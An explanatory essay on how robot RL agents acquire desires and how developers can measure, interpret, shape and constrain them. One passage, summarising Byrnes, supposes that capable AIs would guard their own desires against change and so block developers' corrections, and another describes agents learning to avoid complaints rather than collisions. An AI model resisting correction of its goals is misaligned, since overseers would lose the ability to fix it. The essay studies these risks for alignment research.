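Byrnes's account places desires in a specific part of the program. The developers of a model-based agent know which data structure holds the ratings, even if they cannot interpret it. This does not help locate desires in most of the robots described so far, because they are model-free. Nobody built a predictive model or a planner into them, and they run without their critic after training. If they have desires, these are somewhere in the actor's weights.

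### Desires as the best prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we can attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, without having to say where those desires are. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To compute it, an observer first picks a utility function $U$, which is a guess about what the agent is after. The observer then constructs policies that pursue $U$ with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. A parameter $\beta$ sets the competence: at 0 the policy acts at random, and at high values it nearly always takes the best action. MEG measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than blind guessing does:

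$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse that can move towards or away from some cheese, and the same numbers apply to a robot at a junction with two corridors. Suppose the robot takes the corridor to the address 80% of the time. The best predictor gives that corridor a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Guessing gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, and the robot's score is the difference, 0.19. A robot that always takes the corridor to the address scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

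MEG has some properties that a measure of desire should have. Rescaling the utility function does not change the score, and the score is zero for random behaviour and for any utility function that the agent's actions cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal square next to a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it off course. The score fell as they mixed more random actions into the policy. It also fell when they enlarged the goal region, because reaching it was then weaker evidence of what the agent was aiming for.

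But a robot that always takes the wrong corridor also scores 0.69. The formula allows negative values of $\beta$, which describe agents that minimize $U$. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is not accidental either, and they note that a minus sign could mark these cases.

A more serious difficulty is that the score depends on the situations in which the robot is observed. Take a robot that always follows the open door. In the simulator, where the open door always leads to the address, it scores 0.69 for both "reach the address" and "go through open doors". In a building where the open door is on the side of the address only half the time, it still scores 0.69 for doors but scores 0 for the address. MEG can separate the two desires only if someone thinks to test the robot in such a building and to include doors among the variables. An expressive enough utility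 function also gives any deterministic policy the maximum score for performing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence about goal-directedness, and warn that a low score does not prove its absence.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument is that an observer can describe a goal more or less finely. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and each description can lead to a different prediction if the situation changes. They also consider two mice that watch each other while looking for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move then depends on the other's, so the simple causal model no longer applies, and the methods that replace it quickly require too much computation.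 The same mutual dependence is common in office corridors, where the robot slows down for people who are stepping aside for it.

A measure that depends on the observer's model can still be useful. The developers need to know whether the robot follows addresses or doors, and they can find this out without deciding whether it really wants to deliver parcels. They do have to distinguish unwillingness from inability, because a robot that cannot push doors open might fail to deliver however strongly it steers towards the address. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first tests what an agent can do and then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities.

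### Whether a reactive policy wants anything

A sceptic can say that a policy like the Go1's has no desires. It keeps no memory beyond its own previous action and has no built-in step for comparing possible futures. It probably does not meet Byrnes's definition, which requires options under consideration.

Yet the Go1 recovers from kicks and returns to the commanded speed on varied ground. Something in its weights makes it steer towards an outcome across different situations, so it meets the broader definition in the table. Its desire is narrow and lasts only as long as the command, but the developers still need to know about it. They also cannot conclude from model-free training that a network is merely reactive. The study of Sokoban agents below found that a model-free network can learn to plan without anyone building a planner into it.

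### Why behaviour does not reveal a desire

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with whatever the robot does. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number or applying potential-based shaping also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

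Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open, even for an observer with unlimited data. Suppose the observer knows every optimal action in every state. A reward function $R'$ is consistent with this knowledge exactly when some function $\Psi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

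for every state and action, with equality for the optimal actions and only for them. The observer can choose $\Psi$ freely, then give each optimal action the reward that makes the two sides equal and every other action anything less. Optimal behaviour therefore reveals which actions are best, but not by how much. A robot that always delivers before it recharges might value deliveries slightly more than a full battery, or a thousand times more.

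Mistakes are more informative than optimal choices because they can show how much better one action is than another. Suppose the robot is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$, where $A$ is the action's advantage under an optimal policy. If it turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, then $\beta$ times the difference in advantage is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Turning left is therefore worth 1.39 more if $\beta = 1$, but 0.139 more if $\beta = 10$. An observer who knows $\beta$ can recover this difference. But developers may well remove the random variation from the policy before they deploy it, and the robot then no longer makes these mistakes.

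Even with noise and a known $\beta$, potential-based shaping and actions with uncertain results still leave the reward ambiguous. As an example of the second, suppose that pressing the lift button in the simulator opens the doors half the time. One reward function gives 1 if they open and 0 if they stay shut, and another does the reverse. Both average 0.5 per press, so they lead to identical behaviour. In a building where the doors open nine times out of ten, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so an agent that plans with the second function has much less reason to press the button.

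Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen in any state where the new environment behaves differently from the old one. In those states, the reward inferred from the old environment places no limit on the average reward of an action in the new one. The proof applies only when rewards depend on where an action leads, and the ambiguity disappears if they depend only on the state and the action. Developers who move a robot from a simulator to a building should still be wary of a reward inferred from its behaviour in the simulator.

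### Whether simplicity or known rationality settles the matter

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is its reward function and the planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$.

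Now define a perverse planner $-p$, which does for any reward function what $p$ would do for its negative: $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R) = \pi$$

A robot that wants to deliver parcels and plans perfectly takes exactly the same actions as a robot that wants to prevent deliveries and always picks the worst plan for doing so. Testing in more buildings does not help tell them apart, because they act the same way in every building. Other pairs of reward and planner also produce the robot's policy $\pi$ but are even less informative. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Another gives a reward of 1 for each action that $\pi$ takes, so a planner that looks only one step ahead reproduces $\pi$.

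Preferring simpler explanations gives little reason to reject the perverse robot, and it favours the zero-reward pair, which attributes no desires at all. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program for $-p$ only has to flip the sign of the reward and then run $p$, so it is barely longer than a program for $p$. Any pair that explains $\pi$ contains enough information to compute $\pi$, so it cannot be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. The zero-reward pair needs only $\pi$ and a few extra instructions, so it is among the simplest explanations.

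The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since an odd enough language could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is much more complicated than these degenerate ones, citing as support the variety of human biases and of human judgements about what is rational.

Unlike an observer of humans, a robot's developers know that training pushed the policy towards higher reward, which makes a perverse planner very unlikely in the situations that training covered. Armstrong and Mindermann say that inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour always requires an assumption about the planner, and this one has good support. But it still doesn't give a unique answer, because the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues describe remain even with a known, noisily rational planner. Developers can also infer little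 from the training about situations it never covered, where the robot may stay competent but pursue something else, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

Even when two explanations of a robot's behavior predict the same actions everywhere, it matters which is true once the developers change the robot. For example, if they give it a better planner, it will deliver more parcels if it wants to deliver them, but will stop delivering them if it wants to prevent deliveries.

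### Looking inside trained agents

Since the same behaviour can fit many different goals, some researchers examine the network itself. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained by RL to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

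Mini and colleagues first tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the two diverged, predictions based on three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point of divergence were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Visual closeness to the cheese mattered even when the path length was the same. The agent appears to have had two desires, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it acted on.

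The researchers found that eleven of the 128 channels, or grids of activations, about halfway through the network showed where the cheese was. To check that the agent used this information, they copied these eleven channels' activations from one maze into another. The agent's most likely move at the point of divergence changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

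They could also redirect the agent by setting one of that layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work everywhere in the maze, and moving the cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. Subtracting the activations associated with the cheese made the agent less likely to seek it, but adding them did not make it more likely. The eleven channels are good evidence of an internal target, but they don't fully explain what the agent wants.

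An agent can have a target without having a plan to reach it. Later work looked for plans in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. Planning helps because a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent without a built-in planner. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activations whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than ones that received only the picture of the board. They also followed the plans as they formed and saw the agent abandon routes that turned out to be blocked. When they altered the plans inside the network, the agent's behavior changed.

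*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Individual channels record future moves. For example, a channel for "right" is active on the squares from which a box will later move right. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares until they meet. When obstacles block a path, a negative signal travels back along it.

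To test this description, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the box and agent channels to make the agent take a different action worked in 88.1% of 10,000 cases. When the researchers multiplied the strength of the connections that extend paths by 1.4, the agent solved a puzzle on a 40×40 board, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. The main results held in four more networks trained from different starting weights.

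These experiments answer part of the sceptic's case. Ordinary trial and error produced a network that forms plans, revises them and acts on them. But this network has a memory and runs several rounds of computation for each move, so the result does not extend to a simple controller like the Go1's. A plan also shows more clearly how the agent will proceed than why. In Sokoban it is easy to connect the plan to its purpose, because the planned paths lead to the target squares.

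Internal evidence still needs interpretation. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a study by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a network's activations, using networks trained with sparse or dense feedback as examples. The classifiers' reliability depends on the assumption that sparse feedback produces goal-directed networks. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning. For the maze agent, the form would be a pattern in eleven channels, and the meaning might be "cheese" or "the yellow thing in the picture". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends the combined use of behavioural and internal evidence to agents built on language models.

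### From mazes to robot controllers

None of these experiments involved a robot. The mazes and puzzles have a small set of moves, and the networks that solve them have activations that correspond to places on the board. A researcher can read these activations as a map and find the cheese on it. The Go1's controller has far fewer weights than the maze agent's 3.5 million, but it has no such map. Its layers mix joint angles, speeds and commands, and its actions are continuous, so it is much less obvious what a researcher should look for.

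A robot is easier to study in one respect, because part of its goal is given as an input. The delivery robot's developers can change the address, keep everything else the same, and watch where the robot goes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a measure of goal-directedness has to account for such instructions. A robot that goes to room 12 on Monday and room 30 on Tuesday looks aimless to an observer who ignores the labels on the parcels.

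The developers could also adapt the maze experiment by running the robot in two simulated buildings that differ only in the address, copying the activations of one layer from the first run into the second, and checking whether the robot changes corridor. They would then repeat the test with two buildings that differ only in which doors are open. If the copied activations redirect the robot in the door test but not in the address test, the developers have found a desire they never intended.

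## How the order of experience shapes goals

If the delivery robot turns out to steer for open doors, it acquired that goal at some point in training, and what it had already learned by then influenced what it learned next. Developmental learning uses this effect deliberately by having the robot learn in stages, so that its earlier experience and the goals it sets itself shape what it learns later. To work out such a robot's goals, its developers need to know its training history as well as its reward function.

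### Choosing the next task

The simplest method is a curriculum, a series of tasks that each build on the one before. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used one when they made the Go1's terrain harder as the robot improved. Some developers instead let an algorithm search for training environments that expose the policy's weaknesses.

A robot that picks its own tasks needs an intrinsic motivation, which is an internal reward for exploring or learning that doesn't depend on a user's request. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes three types. Novelty-based motivation rewards the robot for observations that differ from those in its memory, surprise-based motivation for errors in its predictions about the world, and competence-based motivation for getting better at reaching a goal.

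A robot rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck watching a screen of random patterns. It will never learn to predict them, so the screen stays rewarding. Rewarding the robot for improving its predictions avoids this problem, because its predictions of random patterns don't improve with practice.

A common way to reward improvement is to measure learning progress. Let $c_i^{\text{new}}$ be the robot's success rate on task $i$ over its last 20 attempts, and $c_i^{\text{old}}$ its rate over the 20 before those. With $N$ tasks, the robot picks task $i$ next with probability

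$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{LP_i}{\sum_j LP_j}, \qquad LP_i = \left|c_i^{\text{new}} - c_i^{\text{old}}\right|$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ reserves some practice for every task. Suppose it is 0.2 and the delivery robot has four tasks:

| Task | Old success rate | New success rate | Learning progress | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk down a corridor | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 15% |
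| Push open a door | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 45% |
| Call the lift | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5% |
| Climb a ramp | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 35% |

The robot will probably practise doors next because it is improving fastest there. Ramps come second because its success on them is falling, and the formula uses the absolute value of the change. When its success with doors levels off, the robot will practise something else. It will rarely try the lift until it succeeds there once by luck, and that first success may depend on a pushing movement it learned from doors. Two identical robots with different early luck can therefore practise different things for a long time.

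### Training on one goal, then another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent's training history affects what it later pursues. They trained agents in randomly generated 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. There were twelve possible goal objects, each combining one of three colours with one of four shapes.

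The researchers first trained twelve agents on one object each. They then trained copies of each agent further on each of eight red or black objects, which produced 96 agents trained in two stages and 108 agents in total. Each stage lasted three million steps. For a later analysis, they added agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had ever had as a goal. This gave 276 pairings, and every agent faced each pairing 100 times.

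Training didn't teach the agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check this, Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. The difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairings and predicted the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores identified the preferred object 89.73% of the time. An agent's choices are therefore fairly consistent, but this figure doesn't measure how well anyone can predict them from the agent's training.

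Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. The two-stage agents showed three further effects:

- **Persistence.** An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it anything in the second stage.
- **Blocking.** An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.
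- **Order.** When two goals shared a feature, reversing the stages could change the agent's preferences considerably. When they shared nothing, the order made little difference.

Blocking probably occurs because an agent that already heads for red things does well on the red cross from the start. For some pairs of goals, the reward didn't drop when the goal changed, so the agent had little incentive to learn about crosses. Byrnes gives a similar reason for why the delivery robot doesn't acquire a desire for taps on the tablet.

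### A model with ten numbers

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their model replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers $w$, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. A list $\phi$ of zeros and ones marks an object's colour and shape, and the object's value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

The matrix $S$ sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature changes the value of others. Given objects A and B, the agent reaches A first with probability $e^{v_A}/(e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}+1)$, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

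The model simulates training by adjusting $w$ in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to reach its goal. A parameter $\tau$ keeps the values from growing forever, so that learning stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If an agent starts a stage with numbers $w_0$ and the maze contains only the goal, it finishes close to

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi$$

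The numerator is the gap between the value that the goal should have and the value it has already. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, none spills over, the target $1/\tau$ is 1, and everything starts at zero. An agent that trains on a red cross then divides the gap equally, giving 0.5 to red and 0.5 to crosses. If it had trained on a red diamond first, red would already be worth 0.5. The remaining gap would be only 0.5, so red and crosses would gain 0.25 each. Other histories work out as follows:

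| Training history | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The table shows all three effects. Diamonds keep their value after the goal changes, a shared colour halves what the agent learns about the new shape, and reversing the order swaps the values of the two shapes. An agent with the second history would slightly prefer a black diamond to a black cross, even though its most recent goal was a cross. In the last row, the goals share nothing, so the order doesn't matter.

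The researchers fitted $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value to the agents' choices, 57 parameters in all. They then compared the model with one that trains on both goals at once, ignoring their order, and with one that uses only the last stage. The table shows how often each version identified the preferred object, first when it also had to account for episodes in which the agent reached neither object, and then with those episodes set aside:

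| Version | Including "neither" | Two objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| Ignores the order | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.28% | 71.69% |

These figures are for agents the researchers used to fit the model, but its predictions were almost as close for agents they held out. A version fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than guessing.

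Knowing the whole history clearly helps, but knowing the order adds less than one percentage point, which is surprising given the striking individual cases. This may be partly because order matters only when two different goals share a feature, as they do in 40 of the 96 two-stage histories in the first analysis. Brown and Young also suspect that their model doesn't yet fully capture the order effects.

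The experiment covers one type of network, one learning algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages, and the researchers trained each agent only once. The preference for shape over colour probably comes from the image-processing network. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This works for coloured shapes, but a delivery robot may value an open door only when it is carrying a parcel. There is also no list of the features that the robot's network uses.

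The results still suggest a test for the delivery robot. Suppose its developers first train it in a building where open doors always lead to the address, then in one where the room signs are also readable. Following open doors earns reward in both stages, so the robot may learn little about the signs. Closing some of the doors on the right route in the second stage would reward the robot for using the signs.

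### Primacy bias

Early experience can also impair an agent's ability to learn. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues described primacy bias, the tendency of deep RL agents to overfit their first experiences and learn less from later ones. In one of their experiments, an agent controlling a simulated quadruped trained very heavily on its first hundred or so data points and failed to recover even after gathering plenty of new data. Periodically resetting part or all of the network while keeping the stored experience improved learning, which suggests that the problem was mainly in the network rather than the data. These agents reused old data many times, whereas PPO, which trained the Go1, discards its data after each round of updates, so the size of the effect may differ.

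Later work found related problems, including networks that gradually lose their ability to learn. Brown and Young also point to gradient starvation, in which easily learned features dominate the updates and keep a network from learning others. They consider their results consistent with these findings, but the maze agents differ in that their reward typically recovered quickly when the goal changed. Developers who watch only the reward during training would notice an agent that has stopped learning, but not one that has learned the new task and kept its old preferences. Much longer training might weaken the early preferences, as some work on other networks suggests, but the maze experiment didn't test this.

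### Goals that the robot sets itself

In the maze experiment, people chose every goal. An open-ended learning robot has no fixed task. It explores first, guided by intrinsic motivation, and users give it tasks later. Baldassarre and colleagues define success as the robot's average performance on the goals that users might request:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \tau(g)}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta} R(g)\big]$$

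Here $\tau(g)$ is the distribution of possible goals (unrelated to the $\tau$ in the maze model), $\theta$ is the controller's weights, and $R(g)$ measures performance on goal $g$. In a laboratory with five objects, a curious robot will probably learn most of what anyone could ask of it. In an office, there is far more to learn than the robot has time for, and curiosity alone might lead it to master the coffee machine, search someone's bag or enter a forbidden room. The robot needs freedom to discover skills, but those skills should serve people's purposes. Baldassarre and colleagues call this the autonomy-alignment problem.

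The paper's proposed solution separates purposes from goals. A purpose is what a person wants, described without reference to any particular place, such as "the recipient has the parcel". A goal is a set of observations that fulfils the purpose in a particular environment, such as a parcel on a desk in one building or in a locker in another. The robot's own purposes are either needs that designers build in, such as keeping the battery charged, or missions that it learns. The paper earlier calls these internal purposes "desires", but they are explicit data structures with a utility attached, and something else might steer the robot's actual behaviour.

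The link between the two sides is an alignment function $f$, which translates the robot's internal descriptions into the person's. If $P$ is the person's purpose and $E$ the set of descriptions available to the robot, then the robot's mission is

$$M = \{\, m \in E \mid f(m) \in P \,\}$$

and its goal in a particular building is the set of observations whose descriptions belong to $M$. The utilities carry over as well, so a description is worth as much to the robot as its translation is worth to the person. Robot and person are aligned if their goals correspond to the same states of the building.

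Suppose the delivery robot represents a completed delivery as "the label matches the room sign and the parcel is off its back", and $f$ translates this as "the recipient has the parcel". The translation works until the recipient moves from room 12 to room 30. Leaving the parcel on the floor of room 12 then fulfils the robot's mission but not the person's purpose. The formalism lets us state this error exactly, but it doesn't supply a correct $f$.

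Baldassarre and colleagues suggest three sources for the translation, each with a drawback. Designers can build a need in, but may describe it badly. Users can explain a mission in words, but the robot may interpret them differently. The robot can also generalise from examples of good outcomes, but it will see only a few, and giving feedback takes people's time.

The paper uses hypothetical trials, not measurements, to illustrate how a user might correct mistakes. A robot has a mission to visit a person during the day, with priority 10, and a need to recharge, with priority 2. It multiplies each utility by its priority and adds the results. During the day it visits the person and neglects its battery, and one night it passes the sleeping person on its way to the charger. The user can correct these mistakes only after seeing them, by lowering the mission's priority to 5 and assigning a negative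 utility to approaching people at night. The robot then recharges when it needs to and leaves the sleeping person alone.

### Specifying goals that do not exist yet

Developers can specify what may happen in a building whatever goal their robot is pursuing, even though they can't write rules about particular goals it hasn't invented yet. For example, "Never enter the conference room while it is in use" applies whether the robot is delivering a parcel or practising with door handles.

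Designers can also restrict the process that produces the goals. If the robot can describe goals only in terms of where it is and where its parcels are, it will never set itself the goal of opening a bag, but it may also not discover that it could hold a door for someone. A richer vocabulary allows more goals, both useful and unwelcome. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest using language as a general-purpose vocabulary, which could express nearly any goal but would introduce the ambiguity of words.

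Finally, a specification can refer to the relation between goals and purposes, for example by requiring every new goal to fulfil some purpose under $f$ before the robot practises it. How much the robot must be able to do depends on the purpose. To deliver one parcel, it needs to reach at least one acceptable state reliably, but to be ready for any future delivery, it needs to reach every acceptable state reliably, including those it never chose to practise. Developers can write down both requirements in advance, but to check the second they need to know which states are acceptable.

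None of this determines which outcomes the trained network will favor. The robot's list of goals may contain only parcels and rooms while its network keeps a preference from an earlier stage of training, as the maze agents did.

### Updating desires too little or too much

The developers might preserve good desires by stopping the updates at the right moment. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers this idea for a hypothetical future AI that is model-based and learns somewhat as a brain does. Such an AI must keep learning about the world to be useful, but its developers could slow or stop the changes to its desires. Freezing the delivery robot's weights, by contrast, stops both kinds of learning.

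If the updates continue, the AI's desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes, so the delivery robot might come to value taps on the tablet after all. If the updates stop early, the AI keeps desires that depend on what it learned first. Byrnes considers this path-dependence a minor problem compared with concept extrapolation, the question of how a desire should apply to situations its concepts never covered. A robot that wants parcels to "reach their recipient" has to decide what this means when the recipient works from home or has asked a colleague to collect the parcel. A person can consult their feelings about a new case, but the AI has only associations that may conflict.

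Byrnes doubts that stopping at the right time can solve this, because a bad desire may come first. Suppose the robot loses reward only when someone complains about a collision. Complaints predict the penalty better than collisions do, so the robot may learn to want to avoid complaints from the first update. There would then be no early period with good desires to preserve. One reader of the essay objected that "over" and "under" suggest there is a safe middle, when an AI can have both problems at once.

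Byrnes examines three more selective approaches:

- Developers could find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AI, make it a very strong desire, and prevent later updates from weakening it or creating a rival. Byrnes proposed a version of this in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it, mainly because of concept extrapolation.
- The AI could protect its own desires by avoiding experiences that would change them, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so as not to become addicted. He expects capable AIs to do this by default, since losing a desire usually makes it less likely to be fulfilled. It helps if the desires are good, but if they are bad, it prevents developers from correcting them.
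- The reward could depend on what the AI is thinking as well as on what it does, and some updates could occur only in certain situations. Byrnes believes that human compassion works partly in this way. People learn it in the presence of others and don't unlearn it when nobody is there, so most of them don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends.

He offers none of these as a solution, and no experiment in the essay tests them. The maze agents do show that path-dependence can arise even when nobody restricts the updates. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross can earn full reward in training with only a weak goal of reaching crosses. This weakness appears only when the agent meets a cross of another colour.

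### How far the comparison with children goes

Developmental robotics borrows its vocabulary from child psychology, and the comparison has some support, since children also explore without instructions and set their own goals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* argues that intelligence includes the ability to create new goals and to recognise when old ones should change, so more intelligence may inevitably bring more autonomy. It adds that humans already have their own alignment problem. Animal learning is a more exact parallel, as Brown and Young's model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts that an animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the reward.

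The comparison is weaker as advice on how to raise a robot. Byrnes argued that upbringing can't make up for a bad reward function, though he agreed that an agent's goals also depend on its training environment. He was replying to a reader of his essay who suggested treating the reward function as a starting point and then teaching an AI good values as one teaches a child. Byrnes cited twin studies, which found that identical twins raised in different families in the same country have personalities about as similar as those of twins raised together. He also argued that children have innate social drives that make them want to learn from people they admire. Without such drives, the delivery robot won't learn from lessons about politeness unless politeness affects its reward.

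Human twin studies may also be a misleading guide to how much a network's training affects its goals. Copies of one maze agent, identical after the first stage of training, developed different preferences when trained on different second goals. Unlike parents, robot developers can run such experiments whenever they like. They can copy a partly trained policy, train each copy on a different next task, compare what the copies pursue and delete those that turn out badly.

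## Constraints: what the robot must not do

The delivery robot's developers can still rule out certain behaviour, whatever goals the robot has learned in training. A constraint is a limit that must hold however much reward the robot could gain by breaking it. A penalty in the reward formula only reduces the reward for breaking the limit.

### Penalties as prices

Suppose a shortcut through a crowded lobby saves the robot time worth 0.2 reward but carries a 1% chance of a collision. With a penalty of $P$ per collision, the expected penalty for the shortcut is $0.01P$, so a robot that maximises reward takes it whenever $P$ is below 20. A penalty of 25 stops the robot from taking this shortcut. In another building, a shortcut with the same risk might save time worth 0.3, and the robot would take it despite the penalty of 25 because the break-even penalty there is 30.

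*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that fixed penalties are often the wrong choice for requirements that nobody may trade away. Finding a suitable weight by trial and error can take a lot of computation. In one example, it took seven training runs to find a weight that made half of a network's parameters zero. Relaxing a requirement is also easier to notice when someone has to raise a stated limit than when they lower a weight, which looks like routine tuning. The range of useful weights can also be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam and colleagues, 2017), a simulated walking robot broke its constraint by a large margin with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

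Sometimes no weight produces the intended behavior. Suppose the robot can also take a side corridor, which saves time worth 0.08 with a 0.5% risk, or a long route, which saves no time and has no risk. The side corridor beats the long route only if the penalty is below 16, and beats the lobby only if the penalty is above 24, so no size of penalty makes the robot choose it. A 0.5% limit on the risk of any route does. But if the limit applies only to the average risk, the robot can do better by flipping a coin between the lobby and the long route, which also averages a 0.5% risk but saves time worth 0.1 on average.

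### Tuning the price to a budget

The usual frame for limits on an average is Altman's constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $d$ to the ordinary Markov decision process. For the delivery robot, the cost could be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost per episode, the task is

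$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A limit of one expected collision per shift, which fitted no reward function earlier, fits this frame directly. To find a suitable policy, many algorithms use a Lagrangian, which combines reward and constraint through a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training then alternates between changing the policy and changing the multiplier:

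1. Start with $\lambda = 0$.
2. Run a batch of episodes and measure the average cost $\hat{J}_C$.
3. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. Improve the policy by ordinary RL, with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward, and return to step 2.

Suppose the only choice is between the lobby and the long route, the budget is 0.005 collisions per delivery, and $\eta$ is 1,000. At first the robot always takes the lobby and has 0.01 collisions per delivery. This is 0.005 over budget, so $\lambda$ rises by 5. It keeps rising until it passes 20 and the long route becomes the better choice. The robot then avoids the lobby and has no collisions, so $\lambda$ falls. It then moves back and forth around 20, and the robot takes the lobby on about half of its deliveries. The multiplier is thus a penalty that the algorithm tunes until the average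 collision rate meets the budget. A fixed penalty is the special case in which $\eta$ is zero.

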